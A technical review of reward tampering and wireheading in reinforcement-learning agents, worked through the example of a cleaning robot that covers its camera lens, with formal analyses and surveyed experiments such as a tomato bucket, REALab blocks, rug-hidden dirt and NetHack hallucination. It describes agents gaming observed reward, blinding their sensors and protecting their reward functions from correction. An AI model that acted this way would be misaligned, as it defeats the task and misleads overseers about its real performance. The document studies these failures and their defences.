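Once a world model predicts some reward for a covered lens, the robot's behaviour depends on how it chooses between plans. The prediction already gives the idealised agent of Cohen and colleagues a reason to interfere with how its rewards arrive. The cleaning robot can also earn points by cleaning, so it will cover the lens only if its model predicts more reward for doing that than for cleaning.

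### The threshold for covering the lens

Cleaning takes 8 of the robot's 15 planned steps and earns 7 points whichever hypothesis is true, because a clean floor also looks clean to the camera. Covering the lens takes 2 steps and earns 13 points if the sensor hypothesis is true and nothing if it is false. Suppose that the cover can't come off, and let $p$ be the probability the robot gives to the cover paying. A planner that compares expected observed reward will cover the lens when

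$$13\,p > 7, \qquad\text{that is, } p > \tfrac{7}{13} \approx 0.54$$

Before any accident, the robot puts this probability at 0.25, so it expects 3.25 points from covering the lens and cleans the room instead. One accident raises the probability to 0.97 and the expected reward from covering the lens to about 12.6 points, so the robot covers it. Over the 15 steps, the observed reward is then 13 instead of 7, and the true reward is 0 instead of 7. The more sceptical robot starts with a probability of 0.001. It still cleans after its first accident, when the probability is 0.09, and covers the lens after its second, when the probability is 0.91.

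A Dreamer-style robot can make this comparison using its reward head's average prediction for a dark frame, without an explicit probability. If that prediction is 0.5 points per step, the cover is worth 6.5 points, less than cleaning, but at 0.6 it is worth 7.8, more than cleaning.

The threshold depends heavily on how far ahead the robot looks. With a horizon of $H$ steps it is $(H-8)/(H-2)$, which is 0.25 for 10 steps and 0.94 for 100. If DreamerV3's critic accurately estimates the rewards beyond the rollout, both plans earn reward indefinitely, and the cover's only advantage is that its rewards start six steps earlier. The threshold is then $\gamma^6$, or 0.982 at DreamerV3's discount, so a robot whose model gives the fault a probability of 0.97 would go on cleaning until a second accident. Looking further ahead makes the robot more careful about an irreversible gamble, but it doesn't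 help once the model gives the fault a probability close to 1, because covering the lens is still faster than cleaning.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

The calculation assumes an agent that compares plans by predicted reward. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, has argued that reinforcement learning doesn't in general produce such agents. He focuses mainly on policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and have no model. In these methods, reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. If a robot earns reward by putting trash away, those are mostly computations for recognising trash, grasping it and carrying it to the bin. The robot may later learn that pressing a button also produces reward, but this knowledge alone gives it no reason to press the button, because training has never strengthened a plan to do so. A robot that already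 aims at a tidy room has a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of tidying.

Turner argues that training selects just as strongly for everything that went along with reward as for pursuing reward itself. He is replying to the common argument that training must select agents that pursue reward because it selects for high reward. For example, if the goal was always the only red object in the room, training also selected for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, but people mostly don't pursue that as such.

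This is a good argument against assuming that agents seek reward by definition, but how far it applies depends on the algorithm. Turner grants that an agent does maximise reward if it explicitly searches for the plan with the most reward, as the theoretical agent AIXI does. Intermediate cases are disputed. AlphaZero, for example, is a game-playing program that combines a tree search with a neural network that evaluates positions. Turner doesn't count it as reward-driven, because it still played extremely well without the search. Critics answer that the network only stores the results of earlier searches, and that its errors matter less as the search gets longer.

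DreamerV3 is one of these mixed cases. Its actor learns by a policy gradient, so reward strengthens the actions that came before it, much as Turner describes, but the actions are imagined and the reward is predicted by the reward head. Part of Turner's case is that a sensible agent won't try everything once, so it may never press the button and form the habit. But trying an action in imagination has no immediate consequences in the real world. If the actor's built-in randomness once produces the two actions that cover the lens, and the reward head predicts 13 points, training makes those actions more likely. The robot could then practice covering the lens many times in imagination before it first covers the real one. MuZero relies even less on habit, because it adds up predicted rewards each time it chooses an action.

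Model-free training doesn't guarantee that an agent won't pursue reward, either. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum discussion of Turner's argument, gives an example with two levers, only one of which pays. A simple network without inputs learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling it if the payout moves to the right one. A recurrent network that receives its reward history can learn to adapt under the same training algorithm. After the payout moves, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, with no further training. The contributor thinks the network has learned a model of the task and now uses it to pursue reward, although the training algorithm has no model. Another contributor describes a simpler case, in which a system generates several answers and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. This selects for predicted reward regardless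 of what the network that generated the answers has learned to pursue.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, analyzes agents that have a world model and a critic. According to *Reward button alignment*, connecting such an agent's reward to a physical button on a wall will generally make the agent want someone to press it, much as a few doses of an addictive drug leave a person wanting more. But Byrnes doesn't think this is inevitable, and elsewhere gives two reasons why an agent might learn about its reward signal without coming to value it.

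Two features of learning can keep an agent from coming to value the reward signal itself. First, in Byrnes's account, credit for an unexpected reward goes mainly to whatever became active in the world model shortly beforehand, and the reward signal comes too late to receive it. Second, credit stops once the reward is expected. A child learns that candy is rewarding, and years later learns that certain brain signals predict the same reward. Because the child already expects that reward from candy, the later discovery doesn't by itself make the brain signals attractive.

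Timing matters little for a Dreamer-style reward head. Its loss pairs the reward at each step with the latent state at the same step, so a dark frame and the point that arrives with it go together. The argument about surprise does carry over, but only up to a point. Suppose the robot's reward prediction is a weight $w_{\text{floor}}$ when the floor is clean plus a weight $w_{\text{dark}}$ when the frame is dark, and that each active weight changes by

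$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r - \hat r)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. After long practice $w_{\text{floor}}$ is 1 and cleaning holds no surprises, so $w_{\text{dark}}$ stays at 0. Then the cloth falls over the lens while the floor is dirty. The robot predicts 0 and receives 1, and only the dark frame is there to take the credit. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the weight after $n$ such steps is $1 - 0.9^n$, which passes 7/13 at the eighth step. The earlier predictor protects the robot only until the fault pays at a moment when that predictor expected nothing.

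Byrnes also suggests remedying this by finding the reward signal in the agent's world model with interpretability tools and fixing its value at zero. For the lens, this would require the model to have a separate variable to fix.

### The delusion box

Turner's objection doesn't apply to agents that maximise reward by construction, and these are the subject of an early formal treatment. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), modelled their agents on AIXI and gave them a "delusion box", which is any mechanism that lets an agent directly modify its own inputs. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action and a small program for the box. The program $d$ turns what the environment sends, $o^e_t$, into what the agent observes:

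$$o_t = d(o^e_t)$$

At first the box passes everything through unchanged. A reward-maximising agent can reprogram it to deliver the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it leaves an existing box alone. Using the box is worth more than $P\cdot 1$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)\cdot 1$, even on the generous assumption that a world without a box pays the maximum. So the agent uses the box no later than when

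$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The threshold ranges from 0.5 for an agent that earns nothing honestly to 1 for an agent that already earns the maximum. The robot averages 7/15 of a point by cleaning, which gives a threshold of about 0.65. Its actual threshold is lower, at 0.54, because cleaning earns 7 points whether or not the cover would have worked, while under the generous assumption it would earn 15.

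Ring and Orseau compared this agent with three others, giving arguments rather than full proofs for each. An agent with a fixed goal, which it recognises from its observations, will have the box produce observations that satisfy the goal. An agent that tries to predict its inputs will have the box send a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it already knows whatever it programmed the box to show. The problem therefore extends beyond reward to any objective that the agent can satisfy by editing its inputs, unless the objective is to learn from them.

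The reward-maximising agent doesn't have to blind itself, because it can alter its reward and leave the rest of its observations intact. The agents that pursue goals and predictions must blind themselves, as must the cleaning robot with its single camera. Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified version of it, the optimal reward-maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its program unchanged, because the box supplies the reward as long as the program runs.

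### Causal diagrams and the remedies they suggest

Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams in their 2019 paper on reward tampering to locate such incentives. An arrow in a diagram means that one quantity may influence another. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can do so and if this raises its observed reward. Influencing a quantity can therefore be an instrumental goal only if the quantity lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. The cleaning robot's diagram has two such paths:

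$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{action} \to \text{floor} \to \text{camera image} \to \text{reward}\\
&\text{action} \to \text{lens} \to \text{camera image} \to \text{reward}
\end{aligned}
$$

The designers want the robot to use only the upper path. If they could remove the lower one, the robot would have no incentive to touch the lens, however capable it was. But a path shows only that an incentive is possible, because the reward might not depend on the quantity on it.

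The paper illustrates tampering with the reward function in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The intended task is to collect diamonds, but the reward function is initially wrong and rewards collecting rocks. It is corrected if the agent passes a tile that represents the user. The agent can also step on two tiles that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. An optimal standard agent makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding and collects them all.

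One remedy has the agent judge all imagined futures by the reward function it has now. If $\Theta_t$ stands for the reward function in force at time $t$ and the agent is planning at time $k$, the sum it maximises changes from

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\text{to}\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Rewriting the reward function no longer raises the sum directly, but it still has an indirect effect because a new function would change what the agent does later. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to protect its present function, so in the grid world it avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as though it would always keep its present function has no reason to protect or change it. This agent doesn't avoid the user, so it gets the correction and collects diamonds. This result requires that the function affect the world only through the agent's actions,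 and that its reward depend only on the state of the world.

A Dreamer-style agent scores imagined futures with its present reward head, but this does not by itself satisfy the rule, because the head predicts the sensor's output. If the recorded experience includes steps after the robot has rewritten the program that counts the points, the head will learn to predict the rewritten program's output. The remedy requires applying the present program itself to the imagined future.

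In two further remedies, the agent has to infer the intended reward function. In direct learning, it treats people's feedback as evidence of what they intended. The designers must specify how feedback relates to intention, because the agent never observes the intention and so can't learn the relation from data. In the counterfactual version, the agent optimises the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed some fixed, safe policy. Everitt and colleagues find that, under assumptions like the ones above, both remedies remove the incentive to corrupt the feedback but leave an incentive to get more of it, for example by forcefully interrogating the user.

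None of this prevents the agent from covering the lens, because covering it changes only the input to the reward function. In principle, a reward function that sees the whole history of actions and observations could reward an agent only if it has followed one approved course of action. The paper concedes that such a function would be of little use, since anyone able to write it could usually program the course of action directly.

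### Rewarding what the model believes

Soon after the delusion box was introduced, Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) offered a more practical answer to input tampering. It proposes that an agent's utility function refer to the agent's learned model of the environment instead of its observations. The robot would then earn points when its model represents the floor as clean. If the robot covers the lens in the dirty room, the image darkens, but an accurate model still represents the floor as dirty for all 13 remaining steps, because covering the lens doesn't remove dirt. The robot cleans because cleaning now earns 7 points and covering the lens earns 0.

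In the short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compares this with a person who avoids methamphetamine because their model of the world predicts that addiction would destroy things they care about now, such as health and family. Turner's tidy robot rejects the reward button for much the same reason.

The proposal needs a learned model that contains what the utility function specifies. *Model-based Utility Functions* acknowledges that the model may contain no match, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. The 2013 note also grants that the model must be accurate, but replies that agents with inaccurate models have simpler and more serious problems than wireheading. Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while drying his hair.

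That reply doesn't cover the cleaning robot. Mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer leads to a wrong prediction, whereas a model can merge a clean room and a covered lens into one state, "rewarded from now on", without making any wrong prediction about value. If $z$ is the model's latent state and $u$ is any utility function defined on it, then

$$z_{\text{clean}} = z_{\text{covered}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad u(z_{\text{clean}}) = u(z_{\text{covered}})$$

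No choice of $u$ can reward one without rewarding the other. Hibbard's remedy therefore depends on the learned model having a feature that represents the fault, and predicting reward accurately doesn't ensure that it has one.

Everitt and colleagues reach a similar condition through a causal analysis. They treat Hibbard's idea as a reward based on beliefs, and conclude that it solves input tampering only if the reward function can correctly infer from the agent's belief state whether the task is complete. A model that learns to predict observations needs to represent progress on the task only if some possible future observation would reveal it. In their example, the agent tapes fake diamonds over part of its camera's view but can remove them. Real diamonds may then come back into sight, so the model needs to keep track of where they are. Giving reward only when the agent's beliefs clearly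 show that the task is complete also encourages the agent to keep its view unobstructed.

The reward function must also decode the model's internal code correctly, or the agent may find belief states that the function decodes wrongly. Different models can encode the same belief differently. One might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as $(0.9, 0.1)$, and another as $(0.1, 0.9)$. A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour in the second. This is a practical worry for DreamerV3, because its latent codes may shift while it keeps training. Anyone who attached a reward to a variable that meant "the floor is clean" would have to keep checking that it still meant that.

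### Checking the reward from somewhere else

Everitt and colleagues (2017) studied what an agent can learn when some of its rewards are wrong, as when a fooled camera reports a clean floor. Their corrupt-reward decision process adds the true reward and a corruption function to a standard decision problem. To get past the impossibility result for unrestricted corruption, they make two kinds of assumption. The first is that some states are known to be safe from corruption and at most $q$ of the others are corrupt. The second is that the environment is easy, meaning that the agent can get anywhere and stay there, and that high true reward is common.

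Even this isn't enough for two natural agents, one that maximises expected observed reward and one that treats observed reward only as evidence and maximises expected true reward. The paper proves that in some environments of this easy kind, both end up with an average regret of $1 - 1/|S|$ per step, where $|S|$ is the number of states. With 25 states that is 0.96, out of a maximum of 1. The second agent does so badly because it can't tell which states are corrupt. It settles on the state that looks best given the evidence, which can be the corrupt one. So an agent that cares only about true reward may still cover its lens if it has no evidence that the camera is unreliable.

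In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it cannot check that reward from another state. Suppose there are two states, with observed rewards of 0 and 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. Now suppose the agent can observe both rewards from each state, and it observes 0 and 1 from both. Any other true rewards would require both states to be corrupt, so the agent can conclude that the true rewards are 0 and 1.

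In general, an agent that maximises expected true reward has an average regret that goes to zero if, for every state, it can learn the reward either from a safe state or by majority vote over more than $2q$ different states. A robot that receives careful human evaluations in the laboratory can meet this condition. So can one that learns what people value from stories, because stories can describe any situation and the robot can hear them almost anywhere. A robot that infers people's aims by watching them is a borderline case, since it sees only what people do around it. In the paper's constructed example, such a robot misperceives a person's action in one state, concludes that the person likes that state, and stays there.

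For the cleaning robot, a camera in the doorway would be enough, as long as the robot couldn't reach it. A world model that also had to predict the doorway camera's reading could no longer treat a clean room and a covered lens as the same state, because the readings would differ. The majority vote, however, requires that corruption depend on where the agent is and not on which state it asks about. If the doorway camera also reports a clean floor when shown a photograph of one, the two cameras will agree and both will be wrong.

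Where such checks are impossible, the paper suggests optimising less hard. A quantilising agent doesn't go to the state with the highest observed reward. It picks at random among all states whose observed reward is at least $\delta$, and stays there. In an easy environment, with $\delta = 1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$, its average regret is at most

$$1 - \Big(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\Big)^2$$

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this comes to about 0.06. In a small grid world with a single corrupt tile, the paper's Q-learning agent (a standard model-free learner) averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.009. A quantilising agent had almost the same observed reward but a true reward of 0.77, although its results varied a lot between runs.

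Quantilising works when good ways of earning reward greatly outnumber corrupt ones, which isn't obviously true for the cleaning robot. If the states that give 1 point are a clean room, a covered lens, a bare wall and a taped photograph, a random choice among them leaves the room dirty three times out of four. Simply adding noise to the agent's choices is no substitute. The paper describes a case where all but one of many actions lead to the corrupt state, and an agent that adds such noise spends nearly all its time there. DreamerV3's random exploration is closer to this kind of noise than to quantilising.

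### When the predicted dynamics are wrong

So far the robot's model has been right about what its actions do. The robot that spins on the spot to remove dirt from its imagined frames is a case of model exploitation, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines by the order in which a model ranks policies. Let $\mathcal T$ be the real transition probabilities, $\mathcal T'$ the model's, and $J$ the expected discounted return, with the reward function the same in both. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

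$$J_{\mathcal T}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi)$$

The first policy is better than the second in reality but worse in the model. Reward hacking is defined the same way, except that the transitions are fixed instead of the reward function, and two reward functions rank the policies differently.

The main theorem concerns large sets of policies, meaning sets that contain some policy together with every slight adjustment of its action probabilities. On such a set, a model can't be exploited only if the policies have the same ranking in the model as in reality, or if they all have the same return in the model or all have the same return in reality. The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some small change raises the return in the model and lowers it in reality, the policies on either side of that change form a reversed pair.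 If no such change exists anywhere, the two rankings are identical. Considering only policies that are close to optimal or nearly deterministic doesn't avoid the result.

The theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists, but not that training will find it or that the reversal will be large. According to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to be a meaningful safety concern.

The paper also proves that every case of model exploitation corresponds to a case of reward hacking. The proof starts with an exploitable pair of models and two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the models rank differently. It keeps the real dynamics and defines a new reward for each combination of state and action, equal to how often $\pi'$ visits it minus how often $\pi$ does, with later visits counting for less. This reward ranks $\pi'$ above $\pi$, and the original reward does the opposite, so the two rewards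 are hackable. The new reward is constructed for the proof, so its existence doesn't mean that any real sensor is faulty.

But some cases of reward hacking have no matching case of model exploitation. Suppose one reward function gives reward for pressing the left button and another for pressing the right, whatever the state of the world. The two functions rank policies differently, but neither depends on the state, so no error about how states change could alter either ranking. The two problems also differ when an agent chooses from a short list of policies. Under mild conditions, there is always some imperfect substitute for the reward function that never reverses the ranking of those policies. The paper gives a counterexample showing that the same guarantee does not hold for dynamics.

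A weaker standard is achievable. Call a pair of models $\varepsilon$-exploitable if they disagree about two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ in both directions. With rewards between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ now standing for the largest error in the model's transition probabilities over all states and actions, this cannot happen as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is no greater than

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

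For $\varepsilon = 1$ this simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A model whose worst error is 1% is therefore safe up to an effective horizon of 11 steps. DreamerV3's discount gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, which would be safe only if the worst error were below about nine in a million. Since $\delta$ is the worst error anywhere, one badly modelled action is enough to break the guarantee. The robot whose model assigns probability 1 to spinning removing dirt has $\delta = 1$ and a safe horizon of 2 steps.

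Covering the lens is reward hacking by these definitions, because observed reward and true reward rank covering and cleaning in opposite orders under the same dynamics. The orders remain opposite even with $\delta = 0$, when there is no limit on the safe horizon. Planning less far ahead, the obvious precaution against errors in the dynamics, can even make covering the lens more attractive to the robot. With a discount of 0.9, which gives an effective horizon of 10 steps, the six-step head start counts for more, and the probability at which the robot covers the lens permanently falls from 0.98 to 0.53.

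## Experiments that give agents a faulty reward signal

In theory, the cleaning robot covers its lens as soon as its model predicts more reward for covering it than for cleaning. To test whether trained agents do this, researchers have built environments with a faulty reward sensor and kept a second score of task performance that the agent never receives. A gap between the observed reward and this score shows that the agent earned reward without doing the task. Explaining the gap is harder, because an agent can also score badly for reasons that have little to do with the fault.

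### Buckets, blue tiles and movable blocks

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes an early test of this kind. An agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The observed reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered, and the true reward is the number that really are. One cell contains a bucket. An agent standing there has the bucket over its head and sees every tomato as watered, so it collects the maximum observed reward while the plants dry out.

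Leike and colleagues trained two agents without world models, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each environment in the suite. With some tuning, both learned to earn observed reward quite well, but they did badly on true reward where the two scores differed. The researchers expected this, and they point out that the test may seem unfair because the agent has no information that distinguishes the bucket from an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters every plant at once.

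*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on text versions of these environments. In the tomato garden, GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 and a true reward of 3.41. Çağatan and Zhao call the gap consistent with exploiting the observations, but a model that wandered into the bucket out of confusion would also produce a gap. The prompt contained only the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions, so the model didn't know what earned reward, and its observed reward was far below the maximum of about 55.

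High scores can also be misleading. In a test of whether agents avoid being switched off, one model got an excellent safety score because it mistook the shutdown tile for an item to collect and walked onto it. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on observed reward in several of the environments. Observed reward rose, but true reward did not improve and sometimes fell. They attribute this to the models' initial competence, which led the models to settle on a rewarding strategy before finding the safe one.

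*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) reports the most direct early test of wireheading, an agent's manipulation of its own reward process, in agents that plan. It extends a demonstration in *AIXIjs* (2017), John Aslanides's platform for simulating approximations of the theoretical agent AIXI. The agent plans ahead as it searches for a reward dispenser hidden in a small grid, which also contains a blue tile. In the original version, stepping on the tile replaces every later reward with the largest whole number that the programming language can safely handle, about $10^{16}$. In the new versions, stepping on it changes the reward function, the agent's observations or the process that generates them. The agents sometimes failed to step on the tile, but they did so consistently when their planning horizon was long enough.

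The researchers supplied most of this agent's world model, including the position of everything except the dispenser. The runs therefore confirm the planning argument but do not show that an agent would learn what the tile does. Majha and colleagues also suggest, without simulating it, that an agent rewarded for its beliefs, as Hibbard proposed, might edit the memory that stores those beliefs or the program that updates them.

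*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) puts the reward sensor inside the agent's physical surroundings, a simulated 3D world without a separate channel for reward. A program records each reward by placing one block at a certain distance from a base block, and the agent reads that distance as its reward. Pushing the first block corrupts the reading temporarily, while pushing the base block corrupts it permanently. In the test task, small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10.

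An agent that learned from these rewards ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them around, because moving a block changed the reading far more than collecting an apple did. A second agent, which imitated demonstrations that it read from the same kind of blocks, collected apples and left the blocks alone. A third, which chose each action for its immediate rating by an adviser, collected apples until it came close to a block, and then picked the block up. None of the three designs requires a world model. Kumar and colleagues describe the agents' behaviour without giving scores, and say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers with the sensor from one that fails to keep it working.

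REALab also lets an agent ask for feedback on an action it isn't taking. Uesato and colleagues used this freedom in a remedy called decoupled approval. The agent takes an action $a$ but asks for approval of a separate action $k$, which it draws independently from the same policy. Suppose that the observed feedback is the correct approval $\delta(s,k)$ plus an error $c(s,a)$ that depends only on what the agent did. The average policy update is then

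$$\mathbb E\big[(\delta(s,k)+c(s,a))\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb E\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

The error cancels out because it is unrelated to $k$ and the average of $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$ is zero. If the agent grabs a block, the false reading is as likely to strengthen any other action as it is to strengthen grabbing. The cancellation fails if the error depends on the question, such as when a corrupted block signals approval only if the agent asks about grabbing blocks.

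### Dirt under a rug

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built an agent similar to the cleaning robot. A 5-by-5 grid contains four dirty cells and a bin. The agent can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or hide it under a rug with a single action. The sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, up to a maximum of 24, and the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. Osei used the sensor's count to train a deep Q-network, a model-free agent that estimates the value of each action. Its final policy used two rugs, made no deliveries, and reached a sensor reading of 23.

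The network's input marks covered cells and empty cells as different categories, so the agent's observations already included the fault feature. The agent hid the dirt anyway because a covered cell and an emptied one add the same amount to the sensor's count. This is a small but clear example of an agent that can tell real success from a false sensor reading but has no reason to act on the difference.

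Osei's remedy penalises each use of the rug, as well as any dirt the agent is still carrying when time runs out. With this penalty and some demonstrations of honest cleaning, the agent reached the same reading of 23 with no rugs and two deliveries. Osei proves that in this grid

$$\text{rise in the sensor's count} = \text{deliveries} + \text{penalised events}$$

so capping the penalised events guarantees a minimum of real cleaning for any given reading. The reported totals for the unpenalised agent don't quite fit: they give a rise of 2, although going from 20 clean cells to 23 is a rise of 3. More importantly, the designer had to know both ways of cheating in order to write the penalty. The results also come from one fixed layout.

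### A failure that resembles tampering

Low true reward doesn't establish that an agent has learned to exploit a fault. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Besides the reward for finishing, each agent earned reward for relieving three artificial "needs": to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need $h_k$ starts at 0.5 and slowly grows. The drive is $D=\sum_k h_k^2$, and the reward at each step is the amount by which the drive falls. Over an episode of $T$ steps, these rewards add up to

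$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t-D_{t+1}) = D_0-D_T \le D_0 = 3\times 0.5^2 = 0.75$$

In half of the runs, an otherwise useless action reset all three needs to zero. The agents used PPO, a standard policy-gradient method without a world model. They learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action and in 2 of 80 with it.

The reward favoured both using the reset and finishing the task, although the agent's behaviour looks like a preference for easy satisfaction over work. An agent that never finishes the task can earn at most 0.75. On each of 200 layouts, Metoyer found a route that used the reset once or twice, finished the task and earned at least 1.46.

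The trained policies were close to random. Their entropy was between 1.84 and 1.94, while choosing uniformly among the seven actions gives 1.95. When needs grew slowly, the agents pressed the reset on 6% to 10% of steps, less often than the 14% expected from chance. When needs grew faster, they pressed it on 19% to 27%. Metoyer concludes that PPO failed to learn the task, which is a weaker claim than that it learned to tamper. One likely reason is that an agent with its needs already near zero gets almost no reward for picking up the key, so it lacks the intermediate rewards that would have led it to the goal. When each press carried a penalty of 0.1, all 20 runs learned the task.

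### A fault that takes skill to reach

In the previous examples, the agent could reach the fault in a few steps. D'Oro's *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* describes a fault that an agent could reach only after it became fairly good at the game. NetHack is a dungeon game with many rules. The task was to get near a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The reward sensor checked whether the Oracle's symbol was displayed in a cell near the agent's symbol.

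The agent's second source of reward was Motif, a method that D'Oro developed with Martin Klissarov and others. A language model, Llama 2, compares pairs of messages from the game, and Motif turns the model's preferences into a reward function. An agent trained on this reward alone explored carefully and survived well but never found the Oracle. An agent trained on the task reward alone learned nothing. An agent trained on the sum of the two rewards met the success condition 30% of the time, without going to the Oracle's level.

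The agent learned to survive near the start for thousands of steps until a monster called a yellow mold appeared. It then killed the mold and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating agent sees monsters as random other creatures, so it stood next to a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the Oracle.

A reader who knew the game objected that this should almost never work. With about 385 monster types, an agent would need some 137 turns beside a monster for a 30% chance of seeing the Oracle:

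$$1-\Big(1-\tfrac{1}{385}\Big)^{137}\approx 0.30$$

A weak character wouldn't survive that long. The paper's other lead author looked again and found that the agent also exploited the "Enter" key, which changes the hallucination without letting game time pass. The agent could press it repeatedly without giving the monster a turn to attack.

The sensor had the same fault in all three training runs, but the agent was likely to have different experiences in each. The task reward is zero until the Oracle's symbol appears, so an agent that dies before then has no reward to learn from. The language model's reward trained the agent to survive and fight, which made the accident with the corpse possible, and the task reward then reinforced whatever behavior had preceded it. The trick didn't come from the language model, but the model's preferences affected what the agent learned. A slightly different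 wording of the prompt produced an agent that went down the levels to look for the real Oracle.

This agent had no world model, so it had to find the whole sequence by chance in the real game. A Dreamer-style agent that had seen hallucinations in some episodes and the Oracle in others could in principle combine the two in an imagined rollout, but nobody has tested this with NetHack's Oracle.

### Screening experience before learning from it

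*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses learned reward as a defence, whereas the earlier experiments treat it as a source of trouble. Its method, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), starts from the remedy in which an agent judges imagined futures by its present reward function. A reward model that keeps learning from the sensor would eventually learn the fault too, so MCVL is designed to keep faulty rewards out of the training data.

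The agent has a reward model $R_\psi$, which predicts the observed reward for an action in a given state, and a value function $Q_\theta$, which estimates the return from then on. Both begin with data in which no hacking occurs. Each new experience then goes through the following steps:

1. The agent compares the reward it received with the prediction of $R_\psi$. If the two are close, it stores the experience and learns from it as usual.
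2. If they differ, the agent copies its networks twice. One copy trains for $l$ steps on the stored experience, and the other trains for $l$ steps on the same experience plus the new one. This gives two forecasts of the agent's future policy.
3. The agent runs both policies from the same starting states and scores each run with its current, frozen networks. If $\hat r_t$ is the reward that $R_\psi$ predicts at step $t$, and $\hat q_n$ is the return that $Q_\theta$ estimates from step $n$ onwards, the score is

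$$\hat G_n = \hat r_0 + \gamma\,\hat r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}\,\hat r_{n-1} + \gamma^n\,\hat q_n$$

4. If learning from the new experience leads to an average score at least as high, the agent keeps it. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

In Box Moving, one of the test environments, the agent should push a box upwards, and it learns during pretraining that this earns reward. A new cell then appears that gives 5 points, but an agent that keeps pressing it pushes the box down. The reward model didn't predict the 5 points, which triggers a check. The policy trained on them keeps returning to the cell. Because the frozen reward model wasn't trained on the bonus, its score leaves out the 5 points but reflects the lost progress with the box, so the agent discards the experience.

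The check was unreliable when it compared the policy before and after a single training step, because one step barely changes behaviour. By the time the behaviour did change, the value function and the reward model had already learned to score it highly. The check therefore has to look more than one step ahead.

Opryshko and colleagues prove that MCVL rejects an experience whenever learning from it would lower the true return by more than

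$$2\Big(\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R + \gamma^n\varepsilon_Q\Big)$$

where $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_Q$ are the largest errors of the reward model and the value function relative to the *true* reward. This assumes exact dynamics and enough test runs. With the gridworld settings, $\gamma=0.95$ and $n=30$, errors of 0.05 and 1 give a threshold of about 2, on a scale where the highest possible return is 20. But $\varepsilon_R$ includes the error at the fault itself. A reward model that accurately predicts a fooled sensor has a large $\varepsilon_R$, and the guarantee then means very little.

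The team tested MCVL on seven tasks, with ten runs each. They added it to two standard model-free learners, DDQN for the gridworlds and TD3 for the simulated robots. In each task, they compared it with the same learner trained on observed reward and with an "oracle" trained on true reward. They also tried a much simpler defence, in which the agent freezes its reward model after pretraining and learns from that model's predictions without checking anything.

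| Task | Fault in the observed reward | Did a frozen reward model match the oracle? |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell pays 5 points, but using it repeatedly pushes the box the wrong way | Yes |
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut costs nothing when the supervisor is away | No |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato | No |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch changes the reward for rocks from −1 to +10 | Yes |
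| Reacher (robot arm) | Holding the tip in one small region for 15 frames pays 50 points | Yes |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | Hitting the ground hard at speed adds ten times the contact force | Yes |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | Running fast with the front end low adds a bonus | Yes |

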